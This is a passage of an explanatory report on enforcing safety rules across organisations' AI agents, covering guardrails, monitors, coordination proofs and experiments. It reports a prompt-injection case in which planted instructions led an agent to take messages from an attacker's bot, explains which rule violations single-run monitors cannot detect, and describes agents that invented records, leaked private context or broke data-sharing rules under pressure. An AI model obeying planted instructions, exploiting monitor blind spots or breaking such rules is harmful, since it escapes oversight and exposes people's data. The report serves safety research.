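# Enforcing shared safety rules across organisations' AI systems: application-layer and infrastructure-layer controls

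## The two layers and the rule that organisations share

When several organisations let their AI agents work together, each can control only its own agents. A safety rule for the combined system therefore needs a check that works even when another organisation's agent takes the action. Such checks sit in one of two layers. The application layer is everything that one participant (an organisation running its own agents in the shared system) builds into or around those agents and can change alone: prompts, program logic, guardrails that block or alter an agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions, and monitors that observe its behaviour and raise an alarm or stop a run. The infrastructure layer is what several participants' agents depend on but none of those agents can change: identity systems, protocols, gateways, hardware and logs.

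### Agents and the links between them

The agents now entering commercial use are built around a large language model. Gradient Institute's report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), divides such an agent into three parts. The model produces the next step as text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, turns that text into an action, such as a database query or an e-mail, and feeds the outcome back as new input. The scaffold supplies tools, files and memory. The agent repeats a loop of planning, acting and observing until the task ends, which distinguishes it from a single prompt or a fixed chain of model calls.

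The loop is also why rules for agents need enforcing while the agents run. Nobody can list in advance everything a broadly scoped agent might do, and its behaviour varies between runs. However, the harness is conventional software, and it can hold back a proposed action until someone approves it. A place where a system can still refuse an action is an enforcement point.

Two agents are linked if the behaviour of one can depend on the other, whether through a structured request between programs, a message in ordinary language or a folder that both use. Reid and colleagues describe how a shared folder caused trouble in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 one agent invented a contact list of 93 people, and a second agent, when asked to look it up, created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that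 later found the file treated it as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

Deliberate links between the agents of different organisations were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that few had deliberately connected their agents even within their own organisation. They consulted only a selection of organisations, so their findings can't be used to estimate percentages. The closest commercial cases are Pactum's agents, which negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents, which book freight for firms such as DHL, but both still deal mostly with humans. An outside agent can also enter an organisation's system without the organisation planning for it. For example, a customer who contacts a service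 desk through an AI browser adds an independently controlled agent to a system that its owner regards as closed.

### Who can switch the control off

Whether a control belongs to the application layer or the infrastructure layer depends on who can change it or turn it off. Where its code runs is a poor guide. For example, an insurer might send all its agents' traffic through a gateway, a server that inspects each request and can refuse it. The gateway is infrastructure for those agents because they cannot alter it. For a hospital that sends files to the insurer, it is the insurer's private control, because the insurer's staff can rewrite its settings in an afternoon without telling anyone. If the three firms in a claims chain hand the gateway to an operator who may change it only with the consent of all three, it becomes infrastructure for each of them, even though its code is the same. The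 layer therefore has to be determined separately for each participant who relies on the control.

Reid and colleagues sort the controls available to a group of organisations by who can act on them: the organisation that deploys the agent, the agreement among the participants, or the infrastructure they share. An agreement can oblige everyone to run a certain filter, but the filter stays in the application layer because each participant still runs its own copy and can disable it, though doing so would now breach the contract. The agreement changes the consequences of disabling the filter, which matters most where a participant would gain from doing so. Where resources are shared, Reid and colleagues say that an organisation that configures its agents to hold back soon loses out to others whose agents take more.

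### One organisation, a federation, or open ground

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. In a federated setting, several organisations interact under rules that they have agreed or that a mediator, such as a marketplace, has set. In an open setting, agents meet on public infrastructure without agreed rules or a common authority. The table shows some of their controls in each setting.

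| Control | One organisation in charge | Federated setting | Open setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and filters on one's own agents | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
| Format and meaning of messages | The organisation | The agreement, with a shared platform enforcing the format | Voluntary standards, which a counterparty may ignore |
| Identity of agents | The organisation's own access system | A shared identity system that any counterparty can check | Public registries, largely immature |
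| Record of a whole chain of actions | One log | Separate logs, useful together only if the participants can join them | One's own side, unless the counterparty follows the same standard |
| Undoing an action | Return to a saved state | The counterparty's cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts | No agreed procedure |
| Testing the whole system | All agents together in a sandbox | A joint exercise, or simulated counterparties | Testers who play a hostile counterparty |

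An organisation loses most of its control when its agents move from working internally to working in a federation. It can no longer provide common identities, a complete record, reversal or realistic testing on its own, though the federation's members can rebuild these together if they choose. In an open environment, there is no such group to rebuild them. Reid and colleagues see two options for an organisation that operates there anyway. It can confine its agents to narrow tasks with few tools, or it can adopt voluntary standards and rely on public services to identify and vet other agents. Payment services have moved early on identification. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made the purchase.

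A system can also move from one setting to another while it is running. Zenity Labs, a security research group, planted instructions in material to be read by an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw. The agent then set up a new Telegram connection and took messages from the attacker's bot. Any rules that governed the agent's normal channels did not extend to this one.

### Sight, power and proof

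A participant in a federated setting may be unable to see what the other side's agents do, control them, or verify what it is told about them. Solving one of these problems seldom solves the others, though people often group them together as "trust" or "visibility".

An organisation cannot see what another organisation's agents are doing because its logs and monitors end at its own boundary, and because it cannot inspect those agents' design, configuration or running state. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity. It hides patterns as well as single acts. Several organisations may each find nothing wrong in their own records while their agents together do something that all the organisations have forbidden.

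An owner's lack of power is clearest after its agent has acted. Once the agent has committed the owner to a deal or sent data across the organisational boundary, the owner cannot undo the action alone. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent authorised to spend $20,000. During a negotiation of several days, the buyer corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. A single firm could reverse such a mistake internally, but here the seller already holds a commitment, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, which works at human speed.

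A participant can give its partners a great deal of information without proving that it is accurate or complete. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic key, but they note that the signature commits the participant to the record without establishing that the action took place. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, raises the same difficulty about identity. An agent's home platform may know which organisation is behind it, but other platforms have no independent way to verify this. Although the article argues for common identity standards without presenting data, the gap it describes follows from how access systems work, since each system can confirm only the accounts it issued.

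If an insurer gives a hospital a live view of what the insurer's AI agents are doing, the hospital can watch the agents but cannot stop them, and it cannot tell whether the view leaves anything out. A contractual right to suspend the agents would let the hospital stop them, but would be of little use if the hospital learned of a violation weeks later.

### A hospital, a claims processor and an insurer

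The hospital and the insurer belong to an invented but ordinary arrangement with a third firm between them. The hospital's agent assembles patient files and sends them to a claims processor. The processor's agent checks the files, turns them into claims and passes the claims to the insurer, whose agent assesses them and sends queries back down the chain. All three firms' agents look things up in a shared registry. The firms have signed an agreement, so the setting is federated, and the agreement contains four rules:

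- **Record rule.** A restricted patient file may not reach the insurer unless the hospital approves or the file has gone through an authorised de-identification step, which removes what would identify the patient.
- **Rate rule.** The agents of the three firms together make at most 300 calls an hour to the shared registry.
- **Stop rule.** Within 60 seconds of a participant's revoking an agent (withdrawing its authority before it would have expired), nobody acts on that agent's requests.
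- **Filter rule.** Every agent that handles patient files runs the agreed outgoing-content filter.

Each rule is a shared invariant, a condition that must stay true of the combined system no matter which participant's agent acts. A house rule such as "our agent never attaches scans to e-mails" is different because the hospital can adopt, enforce and check it by itself.

The rules are hard to keep for different reasons. Under the rate rule, each firm can count its own calls, but the limit applies to the total across firms, which nobody counts. Under the stop rule, the hospital can revoke its own agent immediately, but a request the agent sent ten seconds earlier is already waiting in the insurer's systems, and only the insurer can drop it. The filter rule is hard to verify because the processor can say that its filter is running, and may believe it, but the hospital has no other evidence.

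The record rule raises all three difficulties. Once the hospital sends a file to the processor, it no longer observes the file, cannot call it back, and has no evidence of its own that the file was de-identified. The processor's agent may also copy two paragraphs of the file into a summary that carries no sign of the restriction. Whether three separate sets of local checks could enforce such rules is partly a mathematical question, and there are proofs supporting each answer.

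### Two older arguments about where a check belongs

Computer scientists have argued about where to place checks since long before language models existed, and two of their ideas apply directly to the choice of layer.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel set up by the US Air Force, which wanted to run secret and non-secret work on the same machines for users with different clearances. The panel was concerned that a user with legitimate access might write a hostile program. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for someone to assure that its analysis and tests are complete. Without that assurance, there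 is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

From the second requirement, Anderson concluded that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Designers still overlook this. His example was a Honeywell machine whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and it had already been broken into in several exercises. In the claims chain, an "urgent cases" agent allowed to bypass the shared gateway would likewise become part of the security mechanism and would have to meet the same two conditions.

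A guardrail in the processor's agent falls short of the three requirements, so the hospital can rely on it very little. The processor can alter it, and the hospital cannot establish that every file passes through it. If the guardrail is itself a language model, it also cannot be tested completely. A shared gateway can come closer to meeting the requirements, provided that nothing can bypass it.

The reference monitor was an idea for one computer, though, and Anderson listed its assumptions: reliable identification of every user, physical security and protected communications. He was more concerned about networks, where he wrote that computers accepted each other's messages on the "questionable basis" that the machine at the other end was secure. A malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network. Three firms with no common computer face this network problem, for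 which Anderson recommended further research but offered no design.

The other, opposing idea comes from Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984). *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* considers functions that only the applications at the two ends of a connection can carry out completely and correctly. It argues that a network cannot provide such a function by itself and can at best provide an incomplete version that improves performance.

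Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The disk may return wrong data, the software may garble a block, memory may fail, the network may lose or change a packet, and either machine may crash. A perfectly reliable network removes only the network's own errors, so the applications still need their own check. The receiving side reads the finished copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and returns it for comparison with the original. Once that check exists, making the network more reliable avoids some retries but does not make the result more correct.

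Programmers at M.I.T. learned this from a faulty gateway. The network verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, so the programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one machine swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Parts of an operating system's source code passed through it repeatedly, and the owners of the damaged files had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

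A shared layer can give the same false assurance in the claims chain. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer's and a supplier's agent exchanging a valid order for 18 units of coffee, with the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. A platform that enforces the message format would accept the order. Similarly, a gateway can block any restricted file that isn't marked as de-identified, but it can't check whether a patient with a rare disease in a small town is still recognisable, because that depends on information available to the hospital but not to the gateway.

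Saltzer and colleagues called their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and one of their own examples shows an exception. Applications that need confidentiality should encrypt their own data, but a network may also have good reason to encrypt all traffic, to keep a misbehaving user or program from deliberately exposing information. The file-transfer argument applies when both parties want the transfer to succeed, whereas Anderson's panel assumed a user who wants the check to fail. An organisation choosing a layer for a rule therefore has to consider what knowledge the check requires and who would gain if it failed. Counting calls to the registry takes no medical knowledge, and a firm with a backlog of claims has a clear incentive to undercount its own calls.

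## Stating the rule and finding out whether separate checks can hold it

The four rules of the claims chain are written as sentences in a contract. Before a program can enforce a rule, someone must turn it into a condition that is true or false at any given moment. The firms can then work out whether the condition will hold if each firm checks only its own agents, or whether they must also share a count, a message or a piece of evidence.

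### From a sentence to a condition

Writing the condition means specifying the state (the facts the rule depends on), the events that change those facts, which firm observes each event, and which states violate the rule.

For the record rule, the state has to include each file's restriction mark, any approval from the hospital, any completed de-identification, and which firms hold the file or something derived from it. A violation is a state in which the insurer holds material from a restricted file with neither an approval nor a de-identification on record. If the firms write "holds a restricted file" instead of "holds material from a restricted file", the condition will not cover two paragraphs copied into a summary, and every check built on it will allow them.

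| Event | Hospital observes it | Processor observes it | Insurer observes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital marks a file as restricted | Yes | If the mark travels with the file | If the mark travels with the file |
| The hospital approves disclosure | Yes | If the hospital passes it on | If someone passes it on |
| The hospital sends the file to the processor | Yes | Yes | No |
| The processor's agent copies passages into a summary | No | If it keeps a log | No |
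| The processor de-identifies the file | No | Yes | No |
| The processor sends material to the insurer | No | Yes | Yes |

The processor observes the most, and it is also the firm whose agent would break the rule.

The state for the rate rule is simpler, because it is only the number of calls each firm has made in the hour. But the firms still have to define the hour. If the count resets on the hour, they can make 300 calls at 9:59 and another 300 at 10:00 without breaking the rule, whereas a rolling 60-minute window would forbid this. (The calculations below all fall within one hour, so both definitions give the same results.) The stop rule needs a common clock. The hospital records when it revoked an agent and the insurer records when it acted on that agent's request, so a 60-second limit can't be checked reliably if their clocks differ by 40 seconds.

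### Five kinds of rule

Rules differ in how much a check has to observe to decide whether they are met. Rules about a single action require the least. For example, the filter rule can be stated as the condition "No agent may handle a patient file unless its outgoing-content filter is on." Checking it requires only the proposed action and that agent's current settings.

Some rules depend on the history of a run, meaning one execution of a task from start to finish. For example, an agent might be allowed to disclose any appointment date in a calendar, but no more than four per run, so the check needs a record of what the agent has already disclosed. The stop rule also depends on history, because earlier events determine whether a request is still valid. This rule is difficult to check because that history is spread over three firms.

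The rate rule applies to a total across participants. The record rule governs information flow by restricting where data, and anything the agents derive from it, may go.

The remaining kind requires comparing runs. Suppose the firms also agreed that the processor may mark a claim as urgent, but that the mark must not depend on the patient's psychiatric history, which the insurer is not supposed to learn. No single claim can break this rule. To show a violation, an auditor needs two claims that differ only in the psychiatric history, where the agent marked one as urgent and not the other.

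### When separate decisions are enough

Database engineers faced the problem of separate checks when they began keeping copies of the same data on several servers. Making the servers agree on every change in advance slows the system, but if each server decides alone, the copies can together break a rule that every server followed. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out exactly when servers can safely decide alone, a condition they call invariant confluence.

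An invariant I is a function that returns true or false for any state of the data, and a state is valid if I returns true for it. Two servers start from the same valid state. Each accepts changes without consulting the other, refusing only those that would make its own copy invalid. The servers reach states D₁ and D₂, then exchange their changes and merge them into a common state, D₁ ⊔ D₂. The changes are invariant-confluent if I(D₁ ⊔ D₂) is true for every pair of valid states that the servers can reach in this way.

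Bailis and colleagues proved that this condition is both sufficient and necessary. If it holds, the servers can keep the invariant by local checks alone, while accepting every change that is valid on their own copy and eventually reaching the same state. If it fails, no design can do all of this. The proof of necessity starts with two sequences of changes that are each valid but produce an invalid state when merged. If the servers are disconnected and each receives one sequence, neither can tell whether the other has made any changes. Each therefore accepts its own sequence, and the merged state is invalid. To avoid this, designers must let the servers consult each other, let them refuse changes that may have been fine, or never merge the copies.

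The rate rule fails the test. Starting from zero, the hospital's agent makes 200 calls and the processor's agent makes 150. Each total is below 300, so each firm's check passes, but merging adds the totals to give 350. In Bailis and colleagues' terms, an upper limit on a counter that only increases is never confluent, whereas a lower limit is, because adding can't push the counter below it. If all three firms separately enforce the full limit of 300, they can make 900 calls in total while every check passes.

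The firms could instead split the allowance and let each make up to 100 calls. This is safe because the three totals can never add up to more than 300, and no firm has to consult the others. Bailis and colleagues describe the same method for identification numbers, which servers can issue without duplicates if each draws from its own range. But a split blocks some calls that the rule allows. If the hospital needs 180 calls in an hour, the processor 60 and the insurer 30, the total is 270 and the rule permits them all. Under the split, the hospital can make only 100, so it loses 80 calls while the other two firms leave 110 unused.

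A split of 180, 75 and 45 would have met all of that hour's demand, but it would fail in an hour when the processor has the backlog. To serve every pattern of demand up to 300, each firm would need a limit of 300, which again allows a total of 900. Firms can recover some of the loss by handing unused allowance to one another, but they then have to coordinate by exchanging messages.

Coordination slows a large database. Bailis and colleagues calculated that servers in Virginia and Oregon need 83 milliseconds to agree on a change, which limits conflicting changes to about 12 a second. The claims chain makes at most one call every 12 seconds on average, so the delay would hardly affect it. The difficulties of a shared count for the three firms are mostly organisational, because someone has to run it and everyone has to decide what the agents do when it is down.

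It also helps that only some rules need coordination. A standard database benchmark, modelled on a wholesale supplier, has twelve rules, and Bailis and colleagues found that ten of them are confluent. The other two require consecutive order numbers. By coordinating only when it assigned those numbers, their prototype processed 12.7 million orders a second on 200 servers, about 25 times the earlier record. Similarly, the three firms could share the call count without sharing anything about the claims.

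The record rule is a mixed case, similar to a foreign key in a database, such as the rule that every employee record must refer to an existing department. Servers can safely add employees and departments separately, but a server can't safely delete a department on its own, because another server may be adding an employee to it at that moment. An approval works like the department. As long as the hospital only grants approvals, the processor can check on its own whether it has one for a given file. If the hospital can also withdraw them, the processor may send a file under an approval that the hospital cancelled a second earlier.

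The stop rule depends on how recent each firm's information is, and Bailis and colleagues point out that guaranteeing recency always requires coordination. An insurer that has heard nothing from the hospital for a minute can't know whether the hospital sent nothing or a message failed to arrive. It must either act on requests whose authority may have been withdrawn or refuse requests that may still be valid.

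This test protects only the invariants that someone has written down, so if the list is incomplete, a system can keep every stated rule and still do harm. The test also assumes that every server runs its check. That is reasonable for a database owner who controls all the servers, but among three firms, passing the test means only that separate checks would be enough if every firm ran them. The filter rule passes because no firm's setting can invalidate another's, but the hospital still can't tell whether the processor's filter is on.

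### What a monitor can learn from one run

A monitor that judges runs one at a time has limits, even if it observes everything. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on two older results about these limits. Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that observes a run and can halt it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation becomes definite at some point in the run. For example, a rule against sending a certain file is broken when the file is sent. "The insurer answers every query within two days" is also a safety property, because a violation is definite once two days pass without an answer. "The insurer eventually answers every query" is not, because an answer may always still come.

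Clarkson and Schneider later introduced the term hyperproperty for a rule about a set of runs. The best-known example is noninterference, which forbids secret inputs from affecting public outputs. Proving a violation takes two runs with the same public inputs but different secret inputs and different public outputs, because no single run can violate the rule on its own. A rule is a 2-safety property if two finite runs are always enough to prove a violation.

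Pandey and colleagues apply these ideas to guards that approve an agent's tool calls one by one. In their main example, an assistant arranging a meeting may reveal when its user is free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the agent offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot holds a confidential interview, and the agent offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, and both offers pass every check. Only the difference between the offers suggests that the agent used the reason it was meant to keep private.

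Their purpose rule puts this formally. For any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, hi(t) is the sensitive context, and D selects the part of that context that the purpose authorises. The agent's disclosure is obs(t), and α keeps only the features that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offered. So if two runs agree on everything the agent may use, they must also agree on those features of the disclosure.

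The central theorem is that a monitor that evaluates single runs and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. Any run agrees with itself, so a single run always satisfies the rule. A monitor without false alarms therefore can't flag any single run, including either run in a violating pair. This is true however much of the run the monitor observes and however well it evaluates it, so replacing it with a stronger model wouldn't help.

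The condition that a guard "never raises a false alarm" matters because a guard could otherwise stop the leak by blocking every disclosure once the agent has read the private context, though this would also block a great many harmless messages. Pandey and colleagues therefore leave a designer three ways to detect such violations: accept false alarms, audit samples of runs afterwards, or compare runs as they happen. A designer can also prevent the leak by having the system generate the message from the authorised information alone. The agent then has nothing to leak, but it loses any benefit from the rest of the information.

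Language models' output varies at random, so a single run cannot show whether an agent offered slot 11 by chance or because of the interview. Comparing many runs gives statistical evidence, but no finite number of runs gives certainty for every possible agent.

### The guardrails, the judges and the live agent

To find out what existing guardrails could catch, Pandey and colleagues ranked monitors by what they observe. The lowest profile, P0, observes only the agent's outward behaviour. The next profiles add, in turn, an estimate of the user's intent (P1), labels on data and purpose (P2), a record of where data came from (P3), consent for each action (P4), delegated authority (P5), running totals of what the agent has done and disclosed (P5+), and transfers between domains (P6). Only P7 can compare runs. Out of eight classes of failure, P0 detects none, each further profile detects one more,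 and P7 detects all eight. An exhaustive search of small models confirmed every one of these results. The paper acknowledges that the steady increase of one class per profile follows from how the classes and profiles were drawn up. Only the gap between P6 and P7 doesn't depend on those choices.

Pandey and colleagues then placed six guardrails on the ladder according to their published designs, without running them. Human approval of each tool call covers none of the eight classes, Task Shield covers one, RTBAS three and CaMeL five. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which label data and track the labels, cover seven, with some false alarms in one of those classes. All six guardrails miss the class that requires comparing runs. The scores are upper limits for the automatic systems, since a faulty implementation would do worse than its design. The zero for human approval seems harsh, because a person who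 remembers what they asked for can notice an unrelated tool call.

The team also asked nine language models to act as guards on the scheduling example, with 30 trials each. Eight never blocked a step of the violating runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, did so in 3 trials, but it also blocked a harmless control run in 1 trial. All nine blocked an openly forbidden message to an outsider in all 30 trials, so they weren't simply permissive. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the pair every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

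This experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, since a judge that receives only one run has no evidence to find. The paired trials are more informative because they show that a model can miss the difference even when it has both runs. But Pandey and colleagues report no trials with harmless pairs, so it is unclear how often the models would raise false alarms.

The live-agent test used a rule that a monitor can enforce by watching a single run. An agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total of disclosures. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, though each disclosure was permissible by itself. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A guard that kept a running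 total and refused any disclosure that would exceed the limit prevented all such failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

The running total worked, as expected, because it checks the exact quantity that the rule limits. The purpose guard's failure is the more useful finding, because it shows that a plausible check of the wrong kind can have almost no effect. The failure rate is a poor guide to other agents, since one built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit in the same task.

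The researchers also found no sign that a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, broke the comparison rule. In 80 runs, they found no dependence on the hidden reason, which puts the rate of leaks below about 4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A first analysis had reported a significant leak, but only because the program counted a word that happened to be phrased differently in the two conditions, even though the slots on offer were identical.

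### When two organisations each hold half of the evidence

All of this concerns one agent whose monitor can follow a run from beginning to end. In the claims chain, a run begins at the hospital and ends at the insurer, but each firm's monitor covers only the part of the run inside that firm.

The theorem still holds when a run is split between firms, because a monitor that sees half of a run has no more information than one that sees all of it, and joining the firms' logs reconstructs only a single run. The encouraging results do not carry over, because the seven classes that a single-run monitor can cover all assume that it sees the relevant part of the run. For example, a patient might consent to the disclosure of at most four appointment dates. If the hospital's agent gives the insurer three dates and the processor's agent gives it three others, the insurer has six, even though each firm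 runs the guard that performed perfectly in the experiment, because each guard counts only three. Splitting the run between firms turns a rule about one history into a rule about a total, which fails the confluence test just as the rate rule does.

Labels have a similar weakness. A system such as Fides can track a restricted passage as it moves through the processor's own programs, but not if the file arrives without its label, and tracking ends at the insurer if its software discards labels on receipt.

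Comparing runs becomes harder too. Whoever audits the urgency rule needs both the psychiatric histories and the urgency marks. The hospital has the histories, the insurer has the marks, and the processor, which has both, is the party under audit. Sending the histories to the insurer would disclose the information the rule protects, so the insurer has to send the marks to the hospital. Alternatively, the hospital can send pairs of invented files that differ only in the psychiatric history, if the insurer agrees to report which files arrived marked as urgent.

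### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Two other papers from 2026 argue more broadly that safety does not carry over from components to the systems built from them. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models agents as sets of capabilities, with rules for how some capabilities combine to produce others. In his counterexample, the capabilities are u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and the only rule is that having both u₁ and u₂ also gives f. An agent with only u₁ can't reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can.

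The pattern is easy to find in the claims chain. The processor sends the insurer a de-identified file that still contains a date of admission and a rare procedure. The insurer has its own list of when each member was in hospital. Neither alone identifies the patient in the file, but together they may.

Spera says the mathematics isn't new, since logicians and security researchers have long known that harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one. His claim is about what this means for AI agents. To show that agents often combine capabilities, he examined 900 runs from two public benchmarks of tool use and found that 42.6 per cent contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are usually ordinary work, such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check. The figure measures how often this structure occurs and, as he acknowledges, doesn't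 count safety failures. It also rests largely on automatic labelling, and he lists replications on two further benchmarks as pending.

The paper's remedy is for an analyst to work out in advance all the minimal sets of capabilities that lead to something forbidden. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include one of those sets. Checking a group is then quick, although computing the list of sets can be very slow. In a federated setting, the analyst couldn't start without a full inventory of what every firm's agents can do. A provisional patent covers the methods. The paper's own counterexample also contradicts one of its other theorems, which says that each new capability adds less the more an agent already has. In the counterexample, u₂ adds one capability to an agent with nothing, but two (u₂ and f) to an agent with u₁. The error undermines the paper's proposed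 method for choosing new capabilities, but the counterexample and the check on groups don't depend on that theorem.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a stronger conclusion using messages instead of capabilities. For each number k, they define a sender, which transmits k and stops, and a receiver, which runs a dangerous program if it receives k and otherwise does nothing. Each sender and receiver is safe alone, and a sender paired with a receiver is dangerous only if their numbers match.

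A list of approved agents therefore cannot allow every safe pair without also allowing a dangerous one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. The list then also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is a dangerous pair.

Their other construction is closer to the three firms' situation. A dangerous computation can consist of two steps that are each harmless. If one agent performs both, its monitor has all the evidence, though analysing it may be hard. If two agents perform one step each and pass the result along, each monitor sees only a harmless step, and even a monitor with perfect judgement would let it through. Franco and Gershenson note that a monitor with access to every agent's context would remove this particular difficulty, but that agents belonging to different parties may each have their own safety mechanisms.

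This proof has limits when applied to systems that people actually build. The receiver is a contrived agent that carries a dangerous program and waits for a trigger, and it counts as safe only because nobody sends it any messages during the assessment. A tester who sent it numbers would soon find a small k, though not a long secret one. The paper's broader results, that no algorithm can decide whether an agent is safe, assume unlimited time or memory. For agents with fixed limits, the question can be decided, but in the worst case every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the agent's memory. Franco and Gershenson claim that nobody can verify every agent completely, not that safe agents are impossible to build. Three firms that restrict their agents to a few message types may be well outside the worst case, but they still can't approve each agent in isolation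 and treat the chain as approved.

### Local checks that do add up

A firm can still get a guarantee for the whole chain from local checks if each check states what it relies on. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *VACS*, use it for groups of language-model agents. Each agent j has an assumption Aⱼ about what it will receive from the others and a guarantee Gⱼ about its own actions, and three things need proof:

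- For every agent, if its assumption holds, it keeps its guarantee.
- If all agents keep their guarantees, everyone's assumption holds.
- If all agents keep their guarantees, the shared invariant holds.

For the record rule, the hospital could guarantee that it marks every restricted file before sending it. The processor assumes this and makes two guarantees of its own. Anything its agent derives from a marked file keeps the mark until the hospital approves disclosure or the authorised de-identification is complete, and the processor sends nothing marked to the insurer. The processor can test its part without examining the hospital's systems, and the two firms' guarantees together imply the rule. If the hospital's software writes "confidential" where the processor's software checks for "restricted", both firms keep their guarantees, but the proof fails at the second step because the processor's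 assumption is false.

The method also explains the counterexamples. In Spera's example, the agent with u₁ is safe assuming no partner has u₂, but nobody guarantees that. Likewise, the receiver is safe assuming nobody sends it k. An engineer trying to write the proof would have to state these assumptions and would find them unsupported before the agents interacted.

Assumptions can be circular, for instance when the insurer's queries go back to the hospital and affect what it sends next. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by having all agents act in synchronised rounds. If every agent has kept its guarantees up to the end of one round, all assumptions hold at the start of the next, so every agent can keep its guarantees again. They also require a common vocabulary that a verifier can check, and they exclude agents that act at their own pace. The agents in the claims chain do act at their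 own pace, so the firms would have to extend the proof or impose an order on the exchanges that depend on each other.

The VACS experiments used panels of four agents to answer questions in mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. On the mathematics questions, 14.7 per cent of results were logically inconsistent without the local checks, and none were with them. The researchers set the agents' differing priorities themselves and ran all four in one system, so no agent had an owner who could switch its check off. They describe the work as a proof of concept and say it isn't evidence of operational readiness.

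For separate organisations, each unproven assumption marks a place where one firm depends on another's word. The table applies this to the four rules.

| Rule | Kind | Can separate checks hold it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record rule | Information flow | Only if marks and approvals travel with the data and the hospital never withdraws an approval | A mark that survives copying and summarising, and evidence that the de-identification took place |
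| Rate rule | Total across participants | Not with a limit of 300 for each firm; a fixed split works but refuses permissible calls | A shared count, and evidence that each firm reports all its calls |
| Stop rule | History of one run, spread over three firms | No | News of a revocation that reaches every firm within 60 seconds, and an agreed response when no news arrives |
| Filter rule | Single action | Yes, if every firm runs the filter | Evidence for the other firms that the filter is running |

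## Measuring what prompts, guardrails and monitoring achieve

The hospital has no proof that the processor's agent respects the restriction on a file, but the agent may respect it nearly every time. Researchers can measure how often an agent obeys a rule in its prompt, how often a guardrail stops a violation, and how many violations a monitor catches. Prompts have worked better in some of these tests than the proofs about separate checks might lead readers to expect, although the results depend heavily on the rule and the model.

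### An experiment close to the record rule

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested a rule that closely resembles the record rule. In the experiment, POLIS, an organisation called Alpha holds a restricted file that may go to another organisation, Beta, only after approval or an authorised sanitisation, a step much like the hospital's de-identification.

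The workflow has three agents. Agent A belongs to Alpha, holds the file and plans the task. Agent B is a specialist at Alpha that can do the work without breaking the rule, and Agent C is a specialist at Beta. Agent A can take up to six actions per episode. It can do the task, delegate it, transform the file, ask for approval or refuse. If a guard blocks an action, Agent A keeps control and can try another.

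Sending the file to Agent C always earns a payoff of 10. Keeping the work inside Alpha earns 10 at the lowest pressure level, then 8, 5 and 2 as the pressure rises. Asking for approval before using Agent C earns 9, so Agent A can always obey the rule while giving up at most 1.

The scenarios came in four types: a safe route inside Alpha, a direct conflict between the rule and the most attractive route, an authorised sanitisation, and a case in which an ordinary change to the file could alter the permission shown on it. Combining these with six business settings and four pressure levels gave 96 scenarios. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) each ran all 96 under six treatments, for a total of 384 episodes per treatment. A conventional program carried out the actions and checked whether they broke the rule, so the scores don't depend on an AI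 judge.

| Treatment | What Agent A's prompt contained | What could block an action | Violations | Tasks completed within the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No limit on delegation | Nothing | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Concise prompt | A brief rule about the boundary between the organisations | Nothing | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed prompt | The full rule, and a statement that ordinary changes to a file don't lift its restriction | Nothing | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
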